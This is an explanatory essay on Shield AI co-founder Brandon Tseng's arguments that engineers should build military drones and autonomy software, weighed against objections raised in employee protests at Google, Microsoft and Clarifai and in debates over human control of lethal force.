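# Brandon Tseng on Silicon Valley engineers, ethics and work for the Pentagon

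## Who Tseng is, and the dispute over military work in Silicon Valley

Brandon Tseng, an American engineer and former Navy SEAL officer, is co-founder and president of Shield AI, a company that makes military drones and the software that flies them. In interviews, testimony and letters to staff, he argues that engineers do good by building for national defense. Many people in the industry he hires from disagree, and some have petitioned their employers or resigned over work for the Pentagon.

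Tseng earned a degree in mechanical engineering at the US Naval Academy and then spent seven years in the Navy. NDIA's *Brandon Tseng*, a speaker's biography from a defense industry association, lists a post as assistant chief engineer of the USS Pearl Harbor, with a deployment to the Persian Gulf, and then service as a SEAL, with two deployments to Afghanistan and one to the Pacific. In Afghanistan, he sometimes had to clear buildings without knowing who was behind the door. Before he deployed there, a man playing the enemy shot him in the face with a paint round during a practice raid at a training camp in Mississippi. Tseng recalled his frustration at having had no way to see it coming in a New York Times article that the Times Free Press reprinted in November 2023. Real raids killed or injured several people he knew, according to MyUSNA's *Battlefield to Boardroom*, a profile for Naval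 Academy alumni.

He left the Navy in 2015 and founded Shield AI that year with his older brother Ryan, who had sold a wireless-charging startup to the chipmaker Qualcomm, and Andrew Reiter, a robotics engineer. They wanted to apply what carmakers were learning about self-driving to a drone that could search a building before soldiers went in. Tseng also has an MBA from Harvard Business School. Wang, Yuan and Segal (2025), in *Shield AI*, place the degree before the company, but his time at Harvard and the company's early days seem to have overlapped. Ryan Tseng said at CSIS, a Washington think tank, that his brother had claimed a desk for Shield AI in Harvard's startup incubator by putting his own name tag on it (*Shield AI’s Ryan Tseng on Building an Autonomous Future for the DOD*, 2025).

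### What Shield AI makes

The company's first product was Nova, a small four-rotor drone that flew through buildings without GPS or a remote pilot to look for ambushes. It entered combat use in 2018. Shield AI has since discontinued it because, according to Ryan Tseng, the Pentagon does not spend much on drones of that size. Mathews (2025), in *Shield AI took its drones from the ‘Batcave’ to the battlefield*, describes its replacement, the V-BAT, a surveillance drone about nine feet tall that takes off vertically, stays up for 13 hours and costs around $1 million. Shield AI bought the V-BAT's maker in 2021. The US Coast Guard and Marines use the drone, and Ukraine uses it to find Russian targets that Ukrainian forces then strike.

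The underlying software is Hivemind, which Tseng calls an "AI pilot". Tseng (2023) defined the term as "self-driving autonomy technology for aircraft" in *Written Statement*, a submission to a Senate forum on AI and national security. Hivemind uses data from onboard sensors, such as infrared cameras and radar, to build a model of the surroundings. It then uses that model to plan a route, steer around threats and carry out the mission with nobody at the controls. It has flown F-16 fighters in trials. Shield AI also licenses Hivemind to other users, including Singapore and South Korea, and wants the large established contractors to build it into their own aircraft. As of late 2025, however, that business consisted of demonstrations that brought in little money.

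A fourth product, the X-BAT, is an unmanned jet fighter that needs no runway. It had not yet flown as of early November 2026. Williams (2026) reported in October, in *Shield AI expects to fly its unmanned fighter jet within months*, that the US Navy is putting $150 million into its development. The company's chief executive, Gary Steele, has promised a first flight before the end of the year.

Investors valued Shield AI at $2.7 billion in late 2023, $5.6 billion in 2025 and nearly $13 billion in March 2026. On November 5, 2026, the company announced that it would buy the radar maker Echodyne for $5.3 billion and raise $2.5 billion at a valuation of $28.8 billion. It will receive the new money only if the purchase closes, which it expects in early 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Shield AI buys radar maker Echodyne for $5.3B at a $28.8B valuation*). Its new valuation is almost a hundred times the roughly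 $300 million that Shield AI took in during 2025, so it mostly reflects what investors expect the Pentagon and its allies to buy later. The company's staff has more than doubled in a year, to nearly 2,300, and every end user so far has been a government.

Steele has run the company day to day since May 2025, when he took over from Ryan. Brandon Tseng works from Washington, leads growth, and looks after customers and investors. Arguing for military work is therefore part of his job as well as something he believes in, and he has a large financial stake in persuading people.

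### Raising money for a defense startup in 2015

Silicon Valley's early growth depended on military money. Fairchild Semiconductor, founded in 1957, had defense contracts to make the silicon chips that gave the area its name, and Pentagon research funds paid for much of early computing and the internet. Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The rise of the military-technology complex* traces how Silicon Valley and the Pentagon drifted apart from the 1990s on. This was partly because the founders of social networks and cloud companies were earning too much from consumers and businesses to bother with the Pentagon as a customer. The other reason was distrust of the government, which dated back to the Vietnam War, deepened over Iraq, and got worse in 2013, when Edward Snowden revealed that the government had been hacking technology companies to spy.

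Shield AI mostly ran into the first of these, judging by what the people involved remember. Ryan Tseng told his brother that the mission was amazing but privately thought it "a dumb business". He changed his mind after Brandon took him to meet people who cleared buildings for a living. Investors were harder to persuade. When the founders pointed to Palantir and SpaceX, which already sold to the government, investors replied that those companies didn't count because billionaires had started them. Peter Levine of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz, who now sits on Shield AI's board, told Mathews that venture funding for companies that put the Pentagon first was "really, really uncommon, if non-existent".

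According to Dorm Room Fund's *From Startup to Defense Tech Leader*, the founders met with 30 investors, and 29 said no. The thirtieth offered $5 million on condition that the company drop its military plans and make drones for taking selfies. Ryan Tseng brought the offer to Reiter, who had quit a good job on the promise that the money would come. Reiter said he would "rather go out of business trying to make mission impact" than accept, and they turned it down. Dorm Room Fund, a small early backer, did invest, but about a year passed before the founders got another term sheet. It was for $800,000 and came after Ryan took a bus from San Diego to Oakland to plead with the investor David Frankel over dinner. Their first customer was the Defense Innovation Unit, an office the Pentagon had just set up to buy from startups. In 2017 Andreessen Horowitz led the company's first large funding round.

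This story comes from the founders and from investors who profited by believing them, and it has clearly been embellished over time. But the sum and the condition are the same in several separate accounts. The story is also decent evidence that the founders meant what they said about the mission, because they turned down the only serious money they had been offered at the time.

Tseng has described the mood of those years in two ways. In Shield AI's *8th Birthday Message* (2023), a letter to staff, he recalled people telling him in 2015 that "defense is dumb", that the big contractors get all the work, and that "the tech community won't work with the military". Three years later, in *AI warfare and the race for a million-drone army*, an episode of the business podcast Masters of Scale, the host said that Silicon Valley had shunned defense tech (venture-funded technology companies whose main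 customer is the military) because it was worried about autonomous weapons. Tseng disagreed, replying, "People couldn't even shun it because no one was talking about it."

The two accounts can both be true. The 2023 letter also says that "defense-tech" was not a thing in 2015, and a warning that engineers won't join is a prediction, not a report that they refused. Still, one account suggests that the founders pressed on despite a community that objected to their work, and the other that they were early to a market nobody had noticed. The known facts about the fundraising fit the second better. Investors doubted that a startup could make money from the Pentagon, and Dorm Room Fund's notes from the time list concerns about both a battery that lasted 20 minutes and the general skepticism toward defense. Tseng likes to retell Levine's joke that he invested in dumb ideas and Shield AI was the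 dumbest yet, which is about the company's business prospects rather than the morality of its work.

Ryan Tseng does remember open hostility. Asked at the think tank why defense had looked like such a bad bet in 2015, he said he thought there was "the Maven thing going on at Google" at the time, with a letter, and people "openly against supporting the national security mission". But Google's employees wrote that letter three years later, in 2018, when Shield AI already had customers, a drone in the field and the backing of one of the best-known venture firms. The Tsengs could not have been responding to the Maven protest when they founded the company.

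### The protest over Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program, begun in 2017, that used AI to analyze video from drones. Google supplied some of the technology, and employees feared that better analysis of the video could help the military choose targets for drone strikes.

The protest became public in the spring of 2018. On April 4, *Google Workers Urge C.E.O. to Pull Out of Pentagon A.I. Project* (Shane and Wakabayashi, 2018) reported that more than 3,100 employees, including dozens of senior engineers, had signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. The letter read, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." The signers wanted Google to leave Maven and adopt a policy of never building "warfare technology".

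Management held out at first. More employees signed the petition, and the final total is usually put at about 4,000. Several people resigned. In June 2018 Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract. It then published AI principles that included a pledge not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

So the signers got the first thing they asked for and much of the second. But Maven went on without Google, and by March 2026, according to a Pentagon official, Palantir's Maven Smart System was in use across the whole department. Google dropped the weapons pledge from its public principles in February 2025.

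### Google's return to the Pentagon in 2026

In April 2026, news leaked that Google was about to let the military use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Close to 600 employees signed an open letter against the deal. Google signed the contract anyway and told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military. By early May the letter had about a thousand names, according to an anonymous researcher at Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, cited in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026). The Maven letter had roughly three times as many in April 2018.

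The contract says Google's technology "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. Legal experts who have looked at the wording think it puts no enforceable duty on the Pentagon. Google cannot veto a lawful use, and it has to adjust any safety filter in the model that gets in the government's way. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to stop the deal, posted the terms on X with the comment "Shameful."

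Employee protest worked in 2018 but failed eight years later. Laura Nolan (not the reporter), one of the employees who resigned over Maven, attributes much of the change to the job market. She says that after rounds of layoffs, and with companies hoping that AI will replace some of their engineers, management is less afraid of threats to quit. She also says that Google learned from the first protest and closed many of its internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for employees to find each other. The DeepMind researcher adds that Google never clearly announced the deal internally, and that some colleagues had not heard of the letter. If that is right, the thousand signatures are a poor measure of how many people at Google object.

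Google's competitors had changed too. OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, which let Google argue that it was doing nothing unusual. The Pentagon labeled Anthropic, the one AI company that refused, a "supply chain risk" and ordered the military and all defense contractors to stop using its products within six months. Anthropic went to court over the label. In 2018 Google had only its own contract to lose, but by 2026 a company that refused could expect to lose business with every firm that sells to the Pentagon.

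Protest still had some effect, however. When OpenAI signed its own Pentagon deal earlier in the year, employees objected, customers boycotted ChatGPT and at least one senior employee resigned. Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologized for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said that OpenAI would renegotiate parts of it. This pressure may have achieved more because it was public and came from customers as well as staff.

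Asked in 2026 whether he felt vindicated by the change in the industry, Tseng said "maybe a little". He meant the change in what investors and governments will pay for, and on that he has a strong claim to vindication. The Google letters concern a different issue. Engineers who apply to Shield AI know who the customer is, but Laura Nolan says her former colleagues at Google took jobs on general-purpose technology and never expected to work for a defense contractor.

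## Tseng's case for building for national defense

Tseng makes his moral case in pieces, mostly to his own staff, to officials and to business audiences. The argument below is a rough reconstruction of that case in its strongest form. Tseng has said or written something close to each premise, but the ordering and the conclusion are not his.

1. Solving some of war's hardest problems would do humanity a great deal of good.
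2. Aircraft that fly themselves can take over the most dangerous jobs from soldiers and can make attacks more precise, which spares bystanders.
3. China and other rivals will build these machines whatever American engineers do.
4. A country whose machines are clearly better can deter its enemies from starting a war.
5. The world is better off if that country is the United States.
6. The machines are hard to build, so it matters whether good engineers work on them.

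Therefore, engineers who could do this work have a strong reason to do it.

### What Tseng has said for each premise

Tseng got the idea of looking to war for problems worth solving indirectly from Elon Musk. In Shield AI's anniversary letter of May 2023, Tseng recalled wondering what to do after the Navy. He had heard Musk say he wanted to work on something that would help the future of humanity, which for Musk meant the internet, sustainable energy and space exploration. Tseng thought this "a great framework" and asked himself, "what is Elon not working on directly that I can?" He had seen "the wretchedness of war", and he decided that solving some of its problems could also have a very big effect. Almost anyone can accept this much, since even a pacifist would agree that war causes enormous suffering, but would choose different problems to work on.

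In *Autonomy at the Tactical Edge* (2025), an interview in the consulting firm Booz Allen's magazine, Tseng explained how the problem he started with, clearing buildings, led him to aircraft. A Naval Academy classmate who flew F-18s pointed out that a drone loses GPS and its radio link when it enters a building, and that jamming was doing the same to much larger drones over Syria. Fighter pilots also faced air defenses so dangerous that the classmate compared their odds of survival to those of someone stepping on a roadside bomb. Software that could search a house by itself might therefore also keep pilots away from those defenses.

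This part of the argument is strong, because an uncrewed aircraft can be shot down without killing a pilot. Tseng's argument about civilians is weaker. He told Masters of Scale in 2026 that autonomy would make the battlefield "more precise and less destructive". But precision spares civilians only if commanders choose their targets well and don't order more strikes because each one is cheaper.

In *Tesla shows us the risks when dominant incumbents fail to be bold*, an opinion article for Defense News, Tseng (2021) compared the Chinese military to Tesla and the American military to General Motors, which kept making good products while a faster rival overtook it. In *U.S. Senate Artificial Intelligence Insight Forum on National Security*, Tseng (2023) called the weaponization of autonomous systems "inevitable". He said it had arguably happened already, because in the 1980s the US fielded a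 version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for Soviet ships and attack them. By 2026 he was saying that the US still led in AI and autonomy but that China was improving faster. His evidence included classified data, which listeners cannot check.

If Tseng is right, an engineer who stays out of the field doesn't keep the weapons from existing. That answers one common reason for refusing, but it doesn't give engineers a reason to join, since a Chinese engineer could make the same argument about America. Tseng also has to show that American superiority does some good, and his argument for that is deterrence.

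He told the senators that AI pilots would be "the greatest military deterrent of our generation". In the Masters of Scale interview, he said that the US parks an aircraft carrier off the coast when it wants to warn a country against an invasion, but that rivals have bought anti-ship missiles that outrange the carrier group. He thinks millions of cheap drones could take over the carrier's role because they would be hard to destroy in one blow and affordable to replace. By his count, the US has lost 40 Predator and Reaper drones since October 2023, at about $40 million each. He also "promised" that Putin would not have invaded Ukraine if Ukraine had put hundreds of thousands of drones on its border a week earlier. Nobody can know that, but the claim follows ordinary deterrence theory, which holds that a country won't attack if it expects to lose more than it would gain.

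Tseng says America should be the country that has the drones because its military dominance has been the "prerequisite" for the world order behind 75 years of growth, and because a country with "a very different value system" would run things differently. He asserts this more than he argues for it. An engineer who thinks American power has done more harm than good since 1945 will reject the argument at this step, whatever the merits of the rest.

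Tseng's emphasis has changed. In *Meet Our Leaders* (2018), an interview on Shield AI's website, he talked only about protecting people and mentioned neither China nor deterrence. It was a short interview about leadership, so the omission may not mean much, but it fits the company's product at the time, which was still Nova. In 2021 Shield AI bought two aviation companies, and Tseng published the article about China that December. The change matters to an engineer considering a job there, because someone who doesn't believe in deterrence could still have been glad to work on Nova. The case for building a fighter jet like the X-BAT depends much more on deterrence and on American leadership being good for the world.

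### Whether more engineers would make a difference

Tseng's complaints about American weakness are mostly about Pentagon spending. The 2021 article blames the Pentagon for spending on "antiquated aircraft carriers, tanks and helicopters". In the Senate statement, he said the Pentagon claimed to be spending $4 billion on AI, yet he could see almost no established AI-based programs aimed at deterrence. If the Pentagon's budget is the constraint, one more good engineer at Shield AI may change little until the Pentagon starts buying.

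Tseng thinks talent is scarce. He told Booz Allen that autonomy is about as hard as landing a rocket from space and that very few companies can do it. But he also told Masters of Scale that two engineers using Shield AI's tools can now build an AI pilot for a one-way attack drone, which destroys itself when it strikes, in under two weeks. Four years earlier, he said, it would have taken 150 engineers 18 months, so the work has fallen from 2,700 engineer-months to about one. His figures don't show whether this makes each engineer much more important or means the company needs far fewer of them.

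The best evidence that engineers matter comes from Ukraine. The first V-BATs that Shield AI sent there didn't carry the Hivemind software and couldn't cope with Russian jamming. According to Mathews, the company's engineers spent about eight months installing it. In the summer of 2024 the drone passed a two-day test against seven jammers, and European governments then paid for most of the V-BATs that went to Ukraine.

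### Whether engineers have a duty to help

If all six premises are true, engineers have a strong reason to work for a company like Shield AI, but not necessarily a duty. The work would be obligatory only if turning it down were wrong, and an act can be admirable without being obligatory. People who give a kidney to a stranger deserve praise, for example, but nobody is blamed for not donating. Good results also don't always make an act permissible, and people who refuse military work often object on that ground.

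Tseng usually describes the work as admirable. In the 2023 letter he called it an "opportunity". In the 2018 interview he applied the basketball coach John Wooden's phrase "the courageous struggle for a noble cause" to SEAL training and, by implication, to Shield AI.

Tseng comes closest to the language of duty in the letter, where he explains why the founders ignored everyone who told them to give up. When something is important enough, he wrote, "you do what honor dictates", even against the odds. The sentence is nearly identical to a well-known remark of Musk's, but Musk said "you do it", so Tseng added the reference to honor. Although "dictates" is a strong word, he was describing his own choice. Honor in this sense is a code that people take on, as SEALs do, so an engineer who has never taken it on doesn't break it by working on search engines.

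In his Senate statement, Tseng makes many demands, nearly all of them on the government. He did write that winning the AI race also requires "unity of effort" from industry, but he described technologists like himself as people "who have devoted our lives to deploying this technology for good", which sounds like a vocation. He also said, without calling enlistment an obligation, that he would support his children if they wanted to enlist, provided that the country's leaders did everything they could to keep any fight technologically lopsided in America's favor.

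Accounts of his Stanford seminar don't include a stronger claim either. The takeaways in Stanford's *Protecting Warfighters With AI and Autonomy in Aviation* concern industrial capacity, Pentagon bureaucracy and the difficulty of founding a company. Recall's *Stanford Seminar* (2024), a machine-generated summary, adds that meeting the families of service members who had died made him want to do good on a large scale, and that he urged founders to pursue meaningful goals even if they might fail. He said in Founder's Story's *He Got 30 Investor Rejections, Then Built a $2B Defense AI Company* (July 2026) that entrepreneurship is "not for everybody" and that, with AI changing what jobs exist, he has no idea what will be right for his three children. Tseng has given other long interviews and may have gone further in one of them, but his usual case doesn't include a duty to work on defense.

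Others in the business go further than Tseng. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who helped found Palantir, uses the word "duties" in the title of *Our Duties as Defense Technologists*, though the title refers to people already in the field, not everyone who could join it. According to Noema's *Silicon Valley Goes To War*, Alex Karp, another Palantir founder, complains in a recent book that the country's best engineers worked on delivery apps when they could have added to its military strength, which comes close to blaming them.

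Tseng's argument would need at least one more premise to establish a duty. One candidate is the principle, defended by the philosopher Peter Singer in 1972, that you ought to prevent something very bad if you can do so without giving up anything comparably important. This would bind a particular engineer only if her work prevented harm that the next applicant would not have prevented, and required only a modest sacrifice from her. Tseng himself describes the sacrifice as large. The principle would also require her to work wherever she could prevent the most harm, which might be in malaria research. And an engineer who spends her life on solar panels fully passes Musk's test, which Tseng adopted.

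A different argument, based on fairness, would still need to show that engineers, unlike accountants or nurses, must contribute to national defense with their careers. Soldiers risk their lives to protect engineers, so perhaps engineers owe something in return. But most Americans contribute through their taxes, and the country has drafted nobody since 1973.

### The recruiting pitch

Shield AI needs people to want the job, but it doesn't have to convince them that they have a duty. Tseng's pitch begins with the mission, "to protect service members and civilians with artificially intelligent systems". The wording has hardly changed since 2018.

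Tseng supports his case with examples of the "mission impact" that, in the 2023 letter, he said made him proudest. Nova finds a suicide bomber waiting inside a building, and a whole platoon gets home to its families. V-BAT intercepts drugs worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Hivemind flies a jet, and adversaries rethink an invasion. He wrote that these moments give him goosebumps. He gave no dates or places, and the jet example is a guess about what foreign governments are thinking.

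These stories leave out the enemy dead. Mathews reports that in April 2025 a V-BAT flew about 80 kilometers into Russian-held territory, found two headquarters and barracks from which Russian crews were flying attack drones, and helped Ukraine destroy them. When the host of Founder's Story asked Tseng what he thinks about when he sees footage of the V-BAT in places where lives are at risk, he said it was "the coolest thing in the world" and very rewarding. His main example was the 100,000 pounds of narcotics that the drone had helped the Coast Guard intercept the year before. An engineer could think the strike on the barracks was justified and still want to hear about it before taking the job.

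Tseng also pitches hardship as a benefit of the job. He said in 2018 that adversity and friendship are what make a journey great, and that some of the most fulfilling days of his life were the ones he spent cold, wet and exhausted in SEAL training. He said building Shield AI would be "incredibly hard" and would suit people "conditioned to love the struggle", who would become better and stronger among teammates they admired. He told Booz Allen that founders should "get ready for the pain train", and in 2026 he said the company has a "warrior culture", by which he means discipline, professionalism and not giving up.

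The same appeal appears in Shield AI's office. MacColl (2024), in *Shield AI’s Founder on Death, Drones in Ukraine*, a TechCrunch profile, described white walls covered in slogans such as "Do what honor dictates" and "Earn your shield every day". Tseng kept a framed Declaration of Independence in his own room and a knife engraved with the SEAL motto "Suffer in silence". When MacColl remarked that the slogans were pretty intense, Tseng replied, "Are they?" He also told her he was jealous of employees who had been to more dangerous parts of Ukraine than he had, "just from an adventure standpoint".

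Shield AI's engineers face some real danger because the company sends them to work alongside its customers, including in Ukraine. In April 2025 Russia hit a hangar in Kyiv where 30 Shield AI employees had been working two weeks earlier. The manager there had moved them because he worried about the attention the V-BAT was attracting, and nobody was hurt.

Hardship and comradeship are good reasons to like a job, but they don't affect whether it does any good. A Chinese drone maker could offer its engineers the same struggle and friendships. In 2018 Tseng came close to saying the struggle is enough when he quoted Wooden's view that it once counted as "success in itself". By 2023 he was writing that the company's growth and technology wouldn't mean anything without a mission that matters. His moral argument depends on the later view, because the engineers' friendships would hardly make up for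 drones that fail or make a war more likely.

### What the company's growth shows

Shield AI grew from over 600 employees in May 2023 to about 1,200 in December 2025, so it can evidently recruit. It is much harder to tell whether the moral appeal attracts them, because so much else changed in those years. Russia's invasion of Ukraine made defense work respectable to many people who had avoided it, and created customers. Venture investment in American defense startups grew more than tenfold between 2019 and 2024, according to figures that Noema cites, and Shield AI alone had raised $1.4 billion in equity by the end of 2025. A company with that much money can hire many people with or without a moral appeal. Large technology companies were also laying off engineers during this period.

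Shield AI's employees also aren't all engineers who might otherwise have gone to Google. The company builds 200 aircraft a year at a plant outside Dallas, and its own staff operate the drones under most of its contracts with the US military. Some of its recruits were presumably veterans, or people who already believed in the work. And a company of this size could fill every job even if most engineers in Silicon Valley found the pitch repellent.

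The number of engineers who turn down an offer from Shield AI on moral grounds, or take a pay cut to accept one, would be more telling. Lonsdale says that "an army of young engineers" is now excited about defense and that they write to him regularly. He has money in the industry, but he is probably right that opinion has moved. He attributes the change to several wars and a national consensus that China is dangerous, which would mean that engineers were persuaded more by events than by any founder's pitch.

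## The case for refusing, and Tseng's answers

Technology workers and students have set out most of their reasons for refusing in four texts. One is the 2018 Google letter against Project Maven. In a second, from October 2018, an anonymous group of Microsoft employees asked their company not to bid on JEDI, a $10 billion contract to build cloud computing for the Pentagon. In a third, also from 2018, more than 100 engineering students at Stanford and other schools pledged not to help develop "technologies of war". The fourth is the 2026 Google letter, which asked the company to turn down classified military work.

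The texts contain four objections. People who build military technology share responsibility for the killing it assists. They lose control of the technology once they hand it over. The technology may lead to weapons that kill without a human decision. Many of the people building it never agreed to work for the military. An engineer can hold any one of these objections without the others. For example, she might think that killing in a just war is permissible and still worry about which wars her software will be used in.

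Tseng does not appear to have replied to the Maven protesters by name. The known remarks about Maven come from his brother Ryan, who describes the protest but doesn't answer it. Brandon's answers have to be pieced together from what he has told senators and interviewers.

### Complicity in killing

In 2018, Diane Greene, a Google director, tried to reassure employees by telling them that the Maven software would not fly drones or launch weapons. The signers of the employees' protest letter replied that this excluded only "a narrow set of direct applications", because once the military had the software, it could easily use it to help with such tasks. They added, "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties." The full text is in Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project*.

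This kind of responsibility comes in degrees. JEDI would have carried a lot of ordinary office computing, and to connect it to killing, the Microsoft employees had to rely on a Pentagon official's statement that the program was "truly about increasing the lethality of our department". Shield AI's work is more directly connected to killing. Its V-BAT finds targets for Ukrainian forces to strike, and Ryan Tseng said in June 2026 that Hivemind was already helping munitions hit their targets in real conflicts (Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Key To Restoring Precision To Munitions*).

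Brandon Tseng doesn't deny any of this. He believes some killing is justified, and he has had to decide whether to use lethal force himself. When Masters of Scale asked whether he wrestles with the idea that war is good for his business, he said, "It doesn't bother me at all." He wants to deter war and, if that fails, to help American and allied forces win.

That is a reasonable answer to the students. In their pledge, which Scientific American's *Antiwar Movement Spreads among Tech Workers* quotes, they reject all work "in the service of destruction", which would seem to rule out arming Ukraine against an invasion. Most people who aren't pacifists will think that goes too far. But Tseng's answer doesn't help an engineer who accepts that some wars are just and wants to know whether her work will be used in one of them.

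The Microsoft employees also anticipated the reply that another company would take the contract. They asked the workers at that company to refuse too, and wrote that "a race to the bottom is not an ethical position". This appeal could work among American companies if enough workers joined in. It is a much weaker answer to Tseng's version of the argument, which is about China, because an open letter from Microsoft employees won't persuade Chinese weapons engineers to stop.

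The students' pledge offers a partial answer by supporting a global ban on autonomous weapons. It is unclear whether rivals would accept one, and Tseng has given two different impressions. In his 2023 Senate statement, he wrote that America's enemies have "no compunctions" about guardrails on AI, apparently meaning that they do without them. In 2026 he said that "even our adversaries have claimed" to want humans to keep the decision over lethal force. If the adversaries mean it, there is something to negotiate, but if they don't, Tseng's own rule about human decisions might put America at a disadvantage. He hasn't said what he would do about that.

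### Engineers who never agreed to military work

The Microsoft employees wrote in their letter that they had joined the company expecting their work would "not cause harm or human suffering". They didn't say how many they were, so the letter is poor evidence of opinion at the company. Medium, which hosted it, confirmed that Microsoft employees wrote it, according to The Hill's *Microsoft employees urge company not to pursue $10 billion Pentagon contract*. Microsoft responded that it had worked with the Pentagon for four decades and that the military used its technology on bases, ships and aircraft, which anyone who joined in 2015 could have found out.

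Employees of Clarifai, a startup that makes image recognition software, had a better complaint. NPR's *When Technology Can Be Used to Build Weapons* reports that the company put staff to work on a secret government contract in a windowless room with its glass doors covered. The chief executive, Matt Zeiler, says he briefed everyone on the project before they wrote any code, but one of them told NPR that many in the room weren't entirely clear what the technology was for. It turned out to be for Maven. In January 2019 Liz O'Sullivan, who explained Clarifai's product to customers, wrote to Zeiler and the whole staff asking, among other things, "Are you going to vet how it's used?" A week later Zeiler told a staff meeting that the technology would probably end up in weapons, including autonomous ones, and O'Sullivan quit the next day.

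Tseng hasn't answered this objection and doesn't need to, because it doesn't apply to people who choose a defense company. Shield AI treats its recruits better in this respect than Clarifai did. But its products change, as they did after Nova, so an employee may have to decide again whether she agrees.

### Control after the sale

Microsoft employees asked how workers would "know whether our work is being used to aid profiling, surveillance, or killing" (reprinted in Gizmodo's *Employees Protest Microsoft Bid for Huge Military Contract*). Google employees raised a more technical version of this worry in their 2026 letter. The Pentagon keeps its classified networks physically separate from the public internet and from Google's systems, so Google can't see what users ask its models or what they do with the answers. The signers wrote that harmful uses "may occur without our knowledge or the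 power to stop them", and that Google could only be sure of having no part in them by refusing all classified work. The Next Web's *Google’s AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* also reports that one signer, the DeepMind engineer Sofia Liguori, thought Google was giving away a powerful tool and all control over it at the same time.

A guarantee is a lot to ask for. A company that sells trucks to the army can't guarantee what the army will carry in them, and few people think it should therefore refuse to sell them. The argument for refusing without a guarantee is stronger for AI models because they can do many more things than a truck, including sorting through data on millions of people. A supplier that can't see how the customer uses a model knows much less than a truck seller about what it is contributing to.

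When Tseng has talked about control, he has mostly addressed the fear that machines won't follow orders. He told Masters of Scale that people think of *The Matrix* and *Terminator*, but that the military certifies these systems and they do what their makers designed them to do. The Google employees were afraid instead that someone they didn't trust would control the machines.

Tseng addressed their worry more directly when the host, passing on a colleague's question, asked if he monitors whether customers use his technology for a "just mission". He said allies can choose not to share what happens on a mission and have a right to "sanitize" their data. Not all the buyers share America's values or laws, he said, but it is better for them to align with the United States than with China, Iran or Russia. The State Department governs exports, and he said he has never totally disagreed with it.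 If a big gap opened between its views and Shield AI's, "it's something we could take a look at", but he doesn't see that happening. Asked whether he trusts the US military to use the technology justly, he said, "I absolutely trust it." He cited his own service and the care the military takes over strikes, and acknowledged that it has made mistakes.

The answer to the colleague's question is basically no. Shield AI would like the mission data, but Tseng says this is because it improves the product. The check happens before the sale, when the State Department decides who may buy. An export license is mainly a judgment about the buyer and American interests, and a country that qualifies can still fight unjustly. Tseng gives a strategic reason for selling to countries with different values, and it would apply whether or not their missions were just.

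A decent defense of this arrangement is that voters can remove a government but not the president of Shield AI, and that it would be strange for a company in San Diego to rule on which Ukrainian strikes are just. That is a good reason for the company not to have a veto, but it doesn't justify ignoring how customers use its aircraft. Shield AI could ask them to report their use and stop selling to those whose reports were alarming, though some would presumably buy elsewhere.

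Tseng's reason for trust, "having been part of that machine", also applies only to the American military before 2015. But he says about two-thirds of Shield AI's revenue last year came from other countries, and he hasn't served in their forces. The host mentioned that the Israelis had used Shield AI's technology in Gaza, and Tseng didn't dispute or discuss this. The company probably knows most about its American missions, since its own staff fly the drones under most of those contracts. It will know least when foreign customers license Hivemind and install it on their own aircraft.

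### Whether a human decides to kill

Tseng seems to give the refusers what they want on lethal force. He told MacColl in 2024 that killing "is a human decision and it will always be a human decision". In 2026 he called it "100% a human decision" and said this was the policy of Shield AI, the Pentagon and NATO.

The Pentagon's policy is looser than Tseng's rule appears to be, though he says the two match. DoD Directive 3000.09, which Tseng quoted to the senators in 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". By Tseng's own account this covers "all systems, including lethal autonomous weapon systems", so the directive regulates such weapons without forbidding them. The quoted wording doesn't require a person to approve each strike, and the word "appropriate" leaves the Pentagon a lot of discretion. MacColl noted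 that the US military wasn't buying fully autonomous weapons at the time but didn't ban companies from developing them.

It may not mean that, however. In the Senate statement, Tseng called weaponized autonomy "inevitable" and described his example, the 1980s Tomahawk, as "arguably the first operational fully autonomous weapon". He meant this to be reassuring, because people doubted the missile at first and later came to trust it. But the missile found its own target after launch, which would break a rule that a person must approve each target. It would satisfy a rule that only requires a person to decide to launch, knowing what sort of target the weapon will look for, but so would almost any autonomous weapon, since somebody has to switch it on.

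Tseng's other remarks fit the looser rule better. He said in 2026 that the systems help carry out the commander's intent and won't make lethal decisions "if humans have not allowed them to do so", which implies that humans could allow it. He also told MacColl that a single person could command a million drones. If each drone made one strike and each approval took ten seconds, the commander would need about 116 days without sleep to approve them all. Many of the drones would only be watching or jamming, but nobody could exercise individual judgment over a force of that size.

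The looser rule is defensible. An officer who orders an artillery barrage doesn't choose each person it kills, and we still say that the officer decided. But Tseng should say which rule he means. Most engineers will hear "100% a human decision" as a promise that someone looks at each target, and the refusers are worried about the weapons that the looser rule allows and the stricter one forbids.

MacColl asked Tseng what would happen if the US changed its position. "I think it's a crazy hypothetical," he said. "Congress doesn't want that. No one wants that." A few days before her article appeared, Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril, had implied that fully autonomous weapons were no worse than land mines.

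### Arming the V-BAT

Shield AI does plan to put missiles on the V-BAT. On January 22, 2026, at an arms fair in Abu Dhabi, the company and the South Korean manufacturer LIG Nex1 announced a contract to equip the drone with a small laser-guided missile for fixed and moving ground targets. Janes, the defense publisher, reported that the missile was still in development. Rogoway reported in *MQ-35 V-BAT’s Capabilities Grow, Micro Guided Munitions Coming Next Year* that Tseng had discussed strike options for the drone at a trade show the year before.

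He has since played the idea down. DroneXL (2026) quoted him in February as saying that the Ukrainians "don't ask for it anymore". Weapons add weight, which reduces the drone's range and flight time, and an unarmed V-BAT can direct much heavier fire from elsewhere. In one case it spotted a Russian air defense system that a HIMARS rocket launcher then destroyed. For anyone worried about complicity, adding a missile changes less than it might seem to, because the unarmed V-BAT was already helping to kill people.

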